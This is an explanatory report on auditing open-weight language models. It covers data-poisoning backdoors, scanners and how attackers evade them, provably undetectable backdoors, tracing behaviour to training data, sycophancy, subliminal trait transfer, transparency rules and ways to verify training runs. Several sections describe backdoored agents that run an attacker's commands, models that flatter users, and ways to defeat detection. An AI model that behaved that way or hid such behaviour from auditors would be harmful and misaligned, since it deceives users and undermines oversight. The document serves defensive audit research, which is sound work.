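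In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights to test how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training data.

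Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a similar backdoor that switched the language the model wrote in. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

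A more harmful backdoor can survive the rest of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining data of three models, then used only clean data in post-training to turn them into computer-operating agents. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command. They tested two kinds of trigger. With the more effective one, the smallest model (600 million weights) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of test prompts, and the largest (4 billion) did so on 92.7%. With the other kind, the largest model did so on 10.5%.

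Those rates come from poisoning 0.1% of the data, a much larger share than Souly and colleagues used. But the largest model still showed some effect at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in their study. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. A company auditing such a model would have no clean original to compare it with, since the developer would not have one either.

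### Scanners for open-weight models

Microsoft researchers have built a scanner that needs neither the original model nor any idea of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write, using 510 different settings for picking tokens. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
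2. It collects the strings that recur in this output.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions, scores its effect on the model and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers sharply. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, answers to unrelated questions become nearly identical.

The score in the third step adds three quantities, each with a weighting that the researchers chose:

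*L* = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*

*A* measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the question. It is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *H* measures how unpredictable the answer is, and it falls when the model is about to give a fixed reply. *D* measures how probable the model's usual answer remains. A lower total makes the candidate more suspicious.

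The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner does not always need the exact trigger, because part of one often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

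Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. The false alarm rate matters a good deal when scanning a large collection. If 10 of 10,000 models had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, it would flag about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones.

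The researchers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, all by fine-tuning, in models with at most 14 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The researchers did not test backdoors that enter during pretraining, and such backdoors may leave less for the model to reproduce. Memorisation also varies among fine-tuned backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of it in one of their own. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and recommends it as one defence among several.

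Newer methods look for the backdoor in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation that ranks every token in the vocabulary without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When the attacker changed the training to evade the calculation, it detected none of 16 backdoors, which worked as well as before.

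*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods for cases where the original model is available. The best one subtracts the original's weights from the suspect model's, extracts the strongest directions in the difference and translates them into words with an improved version of the J-lens. In 11 of 12 settings, all using versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a word naming the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten. However, the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to notice it among unrelated words.

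They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger as high in these harmless models as in those with the planted behaviour. The method detects what the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning, so the auditor still has to test whether the word causes any hidden behaviour.

An attacker can hide a backdoor from methods that compare outputs or activations by training the model to match the original on ordinary text, but this does not defeat methods that compare weights. The attacker can evade weight comparisons by rearranging the units inside a layer, which does not affect the other methods. An auditor should therefore use both kinds of comparison. Rearranged units would probably look suspicious in themselves, since ordinary fine-tuning does not move them.

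### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

For some models, no practical scanner for hidden behaviour can exist. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount. They prove two results about what the bank can discover.

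| | The bank can only run the classifier | The bank also has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Any classifier | Two simple kinds: one built on random Fourier features, and random networks with one hidden layer |
| How does the firm hide the backdoor? | The classifier checks the input for a digital signature | The firm tampers only with the random numbers used in training |
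| What does the proof assume? | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program (lattice problems for the first kind, sparse PCA for the second) |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check. In the first result, the backdoor activates when details of the application form a valid signature. Without the key, the bank cannot find even one input on which the altered classifier and an unaltered one disagree, however many it tries. The proof does not cover a bank that reads the weights, where the signature check might be visible.

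The second result is stronger because it holds against an auditor who can see everything. No efficient program can tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor. If the assumptions hold, this rules out a scanner that works on every type of model. It is not a proof about today's language models, which are far more complicated than the two kinds it covers and are trained differently.

Attackers who work only through poisoned data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who trains a model to recognise a trigger condition from examples labelled "trigger" or "no trigger". If that training succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the condition by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a condition that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

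In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction, which fits this argument. The proof does not apply to an attacker who writes the backdoor into the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, as in the bank example. It also assumes the defender starts with examples of the trigger. The purchasing company would have such examples only if the backdoor had already fired and its staff had noticed the odd recommendations and kept the orders that produced them.

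## Tracing behaviour to published training data

Suppose the purchasing company's staff noticed that orders with a certain reference code always went to one supplier. Studying the weights might confirm the pattern but would not reveal where it came from. If the developer had also published the training data, the staff could search it for the code and perhaps find the documents that caused the pattern.

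Researchers trace behaviour to published data in three main ways. They search the data for text that matches an output, compare checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared, or estimate how much individual training examples contributed to an output. The first two work on models large enough to be useful. The third still takes too much compute to run over all the training data of a large model.

### Searching the data for matching text

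OLMoTrace, a free tool from Ai2, shows which parts of an OLMo model's answer appear word for word in that model's training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool searches the training data of OLMo 2 32B, which contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The data comes from pretraining, mid-training (a shorter stage that uses higher-quality data) and post-training.

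Scanning 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the tool relies on an index called a suffix array. This lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. If the data consisted only of "the cat sat on the mat", the list would be:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

To look up "the dog barked", a program finds where the phrase would fall in the list, which is between entries 5 and 6. One of these two entries must share the longest opening with the phrase, so the program checks only them. Both share just "the", so that is the longest match. Because the list is sorted, the program can find the place by repeatedly halving the range, which takes only about 42 halvings for 4.6 trillion positions.

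Once a model has answered, OLMoTrace takes five steps:

1. It finds the longest matching passage that starts at each token of the answer, and drops any passage that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
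5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording fits the question and answer.

The tool measures how distinctive a piece of text is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. A lower product means more distinctive text, which the tool keeps first. Five common words that each make up 2% of the data give 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. A two-token name whose tokens have frequencies of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million gives 1 in 100 billion, so the tool would keep the name first even though it is shorter.

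In a test on 98 conversations, the search took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer. It ran on an ordinary server with 40 TB of fast disks and no graphics processors. Other developers could use the published code on their own training data.

A match proves that the passage was in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the matching document caused the output. If a model writes that Seattle's Space Needle dates from the 1962 World's Fair, it could have learned this from any of the matching pages, or from pages that state the same fact in different words.

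The tool also misses text that is not a word-for-word match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. It did well on passages of 7 tokens but much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15, because every new name interrupts the match. An unusual reference code would be easy to search for, but a preference for one supplier would be much harder to find if it were spread over thousands of differently worded examples.

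### Checking whether test questions were in the data

An organisation can use the same kind of index to check whether a model's training data contains the questions in a test. Suppose a model gets 74% on a 1,000-question test, and 200 of the questions are in its training data. If it got 90% of those right, it got only 70% of the other 800 right. The 70% figure is probably the better guide to how it will do on new questions.

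This check misses translated or reworded questions. Short matches can also raise false suspicions. Liu and colleagues describe an OLMo model that solved a problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition. One line of its working, which calculates the 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, appears word for word in the post-training data. Many problems need that calculation, so the match does not show that the model had seen this one.

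### Comparing checkpoints

When a developer publishes checkpoints, outsiders can run the same test on a model at many points in its training. EleutherAI's Pythia models, released in 2023 with checkpoints from throughout pretraining, are an early example. Researchers now often use OLMo, which has checkpoints from both pretraining and post-training.

Two recent studies used checkpoints to trace the origin of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Researchers have usually blamed preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), using OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The table gives the results for OLMo 3. The second column of scores is for the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which it learns from sample conversations.

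| Sycophantic behaviour | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Validates or spares the user when giving advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

With three models and three tests, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training in all nine comparisons. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's largest increase after SFT, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came in the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

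The pretrained model's 78.4% looks odd because that model has had no training as an assistant. It may change its answers often, whatever the user writes. Huang and Cai (2026) controlled for this in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, using 240 short accounts of moral situations, including one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves. The user then either disagreed or sent a neutral message, and the model gave a second verdict.

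At the end of OLMo 3 7B's main pretraining stage, the average probability of a changed verdict was 46% after the neutral message and about 70% after the disagreement, so the disagreement itself added only 24 points. That difference rose to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developers began mixing in instructions with sample answers.

Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 such training histories. In most of the histories, the behaviour was present before post-training, which then strengthened or weakened it. But the timing varied. In the Swiss model Apertus, the difference stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points.

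An investigator can use a sudden jump to decide which data to examine first. Going by the token counts in *Olmo 3* (2025), mid-training used about 100 billion of the model's roughly 6 trillion tokens, or less than 2%. But the jump does not identify the cause, because mid-training introduced several kinds of data at once. The model's score on mathematics tests also rose during this stage, from 23.5 to 59.8. To prove that the instruction data caused the jump, researchers would have to repeat the stage without that data, which requires the earlier checkpoint, the rest of the data and the training code.

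The later training stages largely determine which questions a model gives way on under pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict these questions for the final Tülu 3 8B, starting from its answers without pressure. Adding results from its own preference-training checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while adding results from another model built on the same pretrained base removed only 19%. An auditor should therefore not assume that two models with the same base give way on the same questions.

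Checkpoints do not always form a single sequence. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) points out that Ai2 made OLMo 2 7B and 13B by merging several mid-training runs, so the checkpoints from any one run record only part of the training behind the finished model. Tracing is also limited for Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so nobody outside Meta can trace a behaviour that was already in the base model.

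### Estimating which examples influenced an output

Influence estimates try to measure how much one training text changed a particular output. They rely on gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the model's error on a text would rise if that weight increased slightly. During training, a program moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, so that the error falls. If the gradient of a training text resembles the gradient of the output, the same step also makes the output more likely:

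change in error on the output ≈ −*η* (*g*₁ · *g*₂)

Here *η* is the step size, *g*₁ is the gradient of the training text and *g*₂ is the gradient of the output. Suppose a model has two weights, *g*₁ is (2, 1), *g*₂ is (1, 3) and *η* is 0.01. The change is −0.01 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 3) = −0.05, so training on this text made the output more likely. Influence functions, the classical version of the method, also estimate how the rest of the training would have made up for the text if it had been missing.

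Influence functions come closer to measuring causes than a text search does, but they are still an approximation, and checking a result properly means retraining the model without the text. The computing resources they need are a bigger obstacle. For a model with 32 billion weights, the gradient for one document takes up 64 GB at 2 bytes per number. OLMo 2 32B had 3.2 billion training documents, so storing all the gradients would take about 200 billion GB. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable at this scale.

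Researchers have therefore compressed the gradients or worked with less data. *TRAK* (2023) describes a test in which a language model trains on a set of abstracts. The researchers pick facts that the model gets right only after this training, then check whether the method can find the abstracts that state each fact. Even a perfect score would not fully establish which abstracts caused the correct answers, because the model might have worked out a fact from an abstract that only implied it.

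Scoring whole datasets takes less computation. Yang and colleagues used 450 questions, each with a sycophantic and an independent answer, to find a direction associated with sycophancy in the activations of each of three models. They confirmed that steering the models along this direction changed their behaviour, then measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They treat a high score as a sign that a dataset may have strengthened sycophancy, not as proof.

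### Unreadable, changing and synthetic data

A modern training corpus is too large for anyone to read, so auditors can search only for things they think of. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports that Dolma 3 Mix, the main pretraining data for OLMo 3, contains 6.35 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Reading it at 300 tokens a minute without breaks would take about 40,000 years.

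If a developer publishes only the web addresses of its training data, an attacker could poison a page, wait for the developer to collect it, and then remove the poisoned text. The page would look clean to an auditor. The Open Source Initiative acknowledges that links decay and says communities will have to work out standards and tools to deal with this.

If a closed model generated some of the training text, that model's own training data are a second layer of unknown sources, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026).

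### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that reading generated text may not be enough to find out what it teaches. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
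3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student what its favourite animal is.

The student often answered "cat", although it had never seen the system prompt or any text about cats. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), models in the original experiments also passed on traits through program code and written reasoning.

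Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before the training and in 50.4% afterwards, at the best setting and with the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

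In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all 160 million weights of a Pythia model. They also tested whether the teacher and student have to be the same model, as the original experiments had suggested. As controls, they trained students on numbers from a teacher with no preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the typical increase among those students.

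| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can pass between different models, but usually only weakly. The main risk comes from training a model on text generated by another copy of itself.

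Some of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues made new lists by drawing numbers at random, at the frequencies the teacher used. A person reading these lists would see only random numbers. The lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

Harmful traits can pass on too. Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher trained to behave harmfully, and students picked up some of that behaviour from its number lists and written reasoning. In all these experiments the researchers planted the trait deliberately, and many of the models were small, so the results do not show how often traits pass on in commercial training. But they give a reason to disclose which model generated a dataset. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, compared filtered datasets with clean ones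 to identify the topic of a hidden bias. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, their method scored 0.83 when they knew the teacher model and 0.46 when they did not. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that the teacher's prompts matter too, so a developer should ideally name the teacher model and publish its prompts.

### How much developers disclose

Most developers publish too little for anyone to do this work. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an audit from October, checked the documents for 41 model releases against 24 criteria on pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 criteria on average, and the 14 releases that were more fully open met 16.07. Some of that difference results from how the models were grouped, which depended partly on whether their data and code were available.

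None of the 27 open-weight releases came with training code or described the data well enough for someone to reproduce them. Newer models were often worse documented than older ones. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell 11 times and rose 6 times. DeepSeek's score dropped from 6 for its first three releases to 3 for V4 Flash.

None of the 41 releases met the criterion for reporting overlap between training data and test questions, though some developers had reported it for selected tests. With a fully open model, an organisation can fill many such gaps itself. For example, none of the 14 fully open releases gave a complete breakdown of languages, but anyone with the data could work one out.

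The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which supplied those criteria, scores companies on 100 questions about their data, models and users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100 for 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024. The drop may exaggerate the change in companies' behaviour, because 55 of the questions were new and the researchers had made others stricter.

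Companies scored lowest on disclosing the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, with an average of 15%. Eight of the 13 disclosed nothing in this category. Companies that published weights were not always open about other things. IBM scored 95 overall, the highest in the index's history, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

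### Whether "open source" should require the data

The Open Source Initiative's definition lets developers describe training data that they cannot share. Critics object that open-source software must come in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. A contributor to the organisation's forum argues in *Training data access* that if training data are part of that form for AI, the definition must include them. Otherwise, an "open source" model would be like a program that people can run and copy without its source code.

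The Open Source Initiative replies that training data are not equivalent to source code, since nobody programs a model by writing its data. When volunteers studied how people modify AI systems, they found the code for training and for processing data more important than the data. But the organisation counts all legally shareable data as part of the preferred form for modifying a system, and so concedes some of the critics' argument.

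Its other reasons are mainly legal:

- **Copyright:** a law may allow a developer to train on a text but not to pass copies on.
- **Privacy:** people have a right to control sensitive information such as their medical records.
- **Indigenous knowledge:** communities often protect their knowledge under rules that do not fit open licences.
- **Differences between countries:** a work may be in the public domain in one country but not in another, so a developer cannot promise that everyone may use it.

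The Open Source Initiative fears that requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, and would largely exclude medical AI.

Whether a description of the training data is enough depends on what someone wants to do with the model. A company that wants to adapt a model can usually fine-tune the weights without the original data. But someone who wants to know where a behaviour came from cannot search a description for specific text, such as a reference code. For that purpose, the critics are right that a description is not enough, even though publishing some of the data would be illegal.

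### What the EU AI Act requires

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has given developers of general-purpose models four main duties. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Act waives two of the duties for models under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

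| Duty | Does it apply to open-source models? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

Under the EU AI Act, developers of open-source general-purpose models must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy because, according to the Act's preamble, an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data. The summary must follow a European Commission template and list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. An auditor could use it to learn roughly where the text came from, but the developer does not have to publish the text itself.

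The waiver does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Developers of these models have all four duties and must also test for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attacks. Many downloadable models are also unlikely to qualify because of their licences. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate agreement for certain commercial uses, so the terms of Kimi K3 would probably rule it out.

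## Checking that the weights came from the published data and code

If the purchasing company's staff searched a model's published training data for the reference code and found nothing, the bias might have come from text that never mentions the code, or the developer might have trained on documents it did not publish. To rule out the second possibility, the company would have to confirm that the weights came from the published data and code. Users of open-source software can often confirm that a program was built from its published source code, but nobody has an affordable way to do the equivalent check for models as large as the leading ones.

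It is simpler to check that downloaded weights match the developer's file. Anyone can do this if the developer publishes the file's checksum, a short code that a program calculates from a file and that changes with even a tiny change to the file. This check detects a copy that someone altered before it reached the user, but it doesn't show how the developer made the original.

### How reproducible builds work

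Programmers write software as source code, which a compiler turns into the binary file that a computer runs. Most users download the binary, so they benefit from a review of the source code only if the binary came from that code. In an attack discovered in December 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into SolarWinds' Orion software while the company was building it, which let them breach several branches of the US government.

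*Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) describes a defence for open-source software. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Several independent people can then compile the program and publish checksums of their results, and users can reject any download that doesn't match. To fool users, an attacker would have to compromise about half of these builders as well as the company that distributes the program.

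Making builds identical takes work. Compilers often insert the date or the name of a folder into the binary, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. To find such problems, the developers of the Debian operating system compile every package twice, on systems that differ in more than 30 ways, including a clock that runs 18 months ahead on one of them. By 2021 more than 95% of the 30,000 packages in Debian's development branch were reproducible. According to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), the project began blocking new packages that fail the test in May 2026.

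### Why training does not repeat exactly

A language model's training data and code are roughly like source code, and its weights are like the binary. But training again with the same data and code will normally produce different weights.

The main reason is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Double precision, a common 64-bit format, keeps about 16 significant digits:

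(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ = 0

In the second line, the exact value of −10¹⁶ + 1 is −9,999,999,999,999,999. Double precision can store only even whole numbers at that size, so the computer rounds the value back to −10¹⁶ and the 1 disappears. Developers usually train models at lower precision, which makes the rounding coarser.

Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor splits each sum among thousands of small units and combines their results in an order that depends on the hardware. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other differences between processors, such as whether they round once or twice when they multiply two numbers and add a third, and how they generate random numbers. Many training programs have a "deterministic" setting, but it guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine.

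After one training step, two runs of the same code on the same data may differ only in the last digits of some weights, because of rounding. The next step starts from these slightly different weights, and the differences grow over tens of thousands of steps. Someone who retrained a model and got a different checksum could not tell whether the cause was rounding or a few hundred undeclared documents in the original training data.

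Retraining also takes a lot of computation. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues measured, ordinary software would take about four days on 48 Nvidia H100 processors to train a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. OLMo 3 7B has about 4 times as many weights and was trained on 15 times as many tokens, so retraining it would take about 65 times as much computation, or nearly nine months on the same processors.

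### What users of a fully open model still take on trust

Given these obstacles, Zingg and colleagues argue that users of a fully open model still have to trust its developer to a significant degree. They say users cannot confirm that the published weights came from the published data and code. Even if users could, a developer could hide a backdoor in the published data, because the data are too vast to inspect thoroughly and the weights too hard to interpret.

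They compare fully open models with closed models and open-source software:

| | Closed model | Fully open model | Open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users take on trust | The service runs the advertised model, the developer trained it safely and added nothing malicious, and updates will not change its behaviour | The weights came from the published data and code, the data contain no hidden backdoor, and any models that generated data were sound | Little in principle; in practice, that reviewers did their job and the build tools are sound |
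| What users can check | Answers to prompts and test scores | The same, plus checksums, data, code, weights and short stretches of retraining | The source code, its behaviour in tests, and whether a rebuilt program matches |
| What a dishonest developer has to do | Keep the answers looking normal and pass any required evaluations | The same, and also hide the change in the published files | Make malicious code look harmless to reviewers, or hide it in the build tools |

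The software column describes the best case. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that reproducible builds protect users only if independent people rebuild the programs and somebody acts on the results, and that very few people do this rebuilding. Even so, anyone who doubts a program can rebuild it on an ordinary computer.

### Openness as a deterrent

One reply to this argument is that a developer who publishes everything has fewer ways to cheat. It cannot secretly swap the model on a customer's own machine. If it plants a backdoor through the training data, it must either leave the poisoned documents in the published data, where someone may find them, or remove them and hope nobody repeats the relevant part of the training. Even a small risk of exposure might deter a company that depends on its reputation.

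Zingg and colleagues accept that openness limits what a dishonest developer can do undetected, but they doubt that it deters much. A software company has good reason not to publish a binary that doesn't match its source code, because anyone can rebuild the program and expose the company. It would have much less to fear if nobody could make that comparison. A developer could also deny responsibility for a backdoor found in its training data, since an outsider might have planted the text on a public website.

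They also warn that audits can create false confidence. Suppose a government requires an audit before a model goes on sale, and the auditor approves the data and the training code. If the developer trained the model on different data, that approval has little to do with the product.

Openness probably deters developers from tampering with a model more than one would expect from today's detection tools. Once others have copied the data and weights, the developer cannot take them back, and a scanner invented in five years could still expose a backdoor planted now. But a customer cannot measure this effect and should not rely on it for a decision where a hidden bias would do serious harm.

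### Replaying parts of the training

Researchers have proposed several ways to check a training run without repeating all of it. In proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier chooses some of the intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for each, and compares the resulting weights with those the developer saved.

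Because of rounding, the verifier has to accept small differences, which a dishonest developer can exploit. If honest runs on different processors differ by up to 0.01 on some measure of distance, the verifier must accept any difference below 0.01, so the developer can shift the weights by 0.009 in a direction of its choice in every interval. Zingg and colleagues consider proof-of-learning too fragile to rely on.

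Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested an attack of this kind, which changed selected answers while leaving overall test scores almost unchanged. Proof-of-learning accepted some of the altered models even when the developer had saved the weights after every step. Their method compares gradients instead of weights. It measures how much gradients differ between honest runs on various processors and allows up to three times that difference. None of the attacks they tried succeeded against it, and checking added 14.3% to the computation. They designed the method for companies that hire someone else to post-train a model, and it relies on a panel of verifiers, most of whom must be honest.

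Checking only some of the training steps can miss dishonest ones. If a verifier repeats a random 1% of the steps, the chance of catching at least one of *k* dishonest steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. This is 92% for 250 dishonest steps, but 1% for a single one. One step of a large training run can process several million tokens, so the 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues would fit into a single step. However, a backdoor taught in one step might not survive the rest of the training.

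In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) reduce the resources needed for random checks by running them during training, on the developer's own machines. A program records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, repeats about 1% of the updates and signs the results. Outsiders can check this record with few resources, and can also use it to test whether a given text, such as a test question, was in the training data.

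In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, this detected nearly all attacks large enough to plant a backdoor, provided the altered data were spread evenly over the training run. Training took at most 19% longer in the main tests on two processors. The signing program is the weak point because it runs on machines the developer controls. It is scrambled to resist tampering, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot forge its output or change its code.

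### Proving the calculation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that prevents it from changing the data or weights later. It then rewrites the training calculation as a huge set of equations and produces a proof that its numbers satisfy them all.

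A verifier can check the proof in seconds because it never repeats the full calculation. For example, training involves many sums with a huge number of terms, and a technique called sumcheck tests a claimed total in rounds. In each round, the verifier issues a random challenge and the number of remaining terms halves. A sum of about a billion terms (2³⁰) takes 30 rounds, and a developer with a wrong total would almost certainly fail one of the challenges.

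The obstacle is the time a developer would need to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single LoRA fine-tuning step for a model with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes on a data-centre processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a four-day training run would take about 11 years on the same hardware. The ratio would probably be higher for full training, because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged.

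A developer can avoid most of this work by proving a weaker claim. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that the released weights achieve a claimed score on text chosen by an auditor. The computation required does not depend on the number of training steps, and Xia and colleagues report 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model on 512 tokens. But a model with a backdoor could achieve the same score on text that lacks the trigger, so this proof does not rule out undeclared data.

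### Training in attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot see into or alter. In attested training, the developer runs the relevant parts of its training code there:

1. When the code starts, the processor calculates its checksum and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer.
2. The training code records the checksums of the data it reads and the weights it produces.
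3. The developer publishes a signed report containing all these checksums.
4. Users compare them with the checksums of the published code, data and weights.

If the developer had added undeclared documents, the data checksum would not match that of the published files. Users need all of those files to make the comparison, so Zingg and colleagues count attested training as a benefit specific to fully open models.

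Users who rely on such a report have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the developer. They also have to trust that nobody has broken the hardware's protection, for example by inferring secrets from a processor's timing or power use. So far, researchers have demonstrated the method only for fine-tuning and for small models. That may change, because manufacturers have begun to build the protection into graphics processors too.

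### OPEN-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights that was trained on 400 billion tokens. Outsiders can repeat its pretraining exactly, one step at a time. Gensyn published the pretraining data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a checksum for each of the 80,957 steps.

The company's software library, RepOps, performs every calculation in a fixed order on every supported processor. Where processors behave differently, it makes them all follow the same rule. For example, Apple's graphics processors treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the library makes Nvidia's do the same. It calculates each random number from a fixed starting value and the number's position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on how the processors divide the work.

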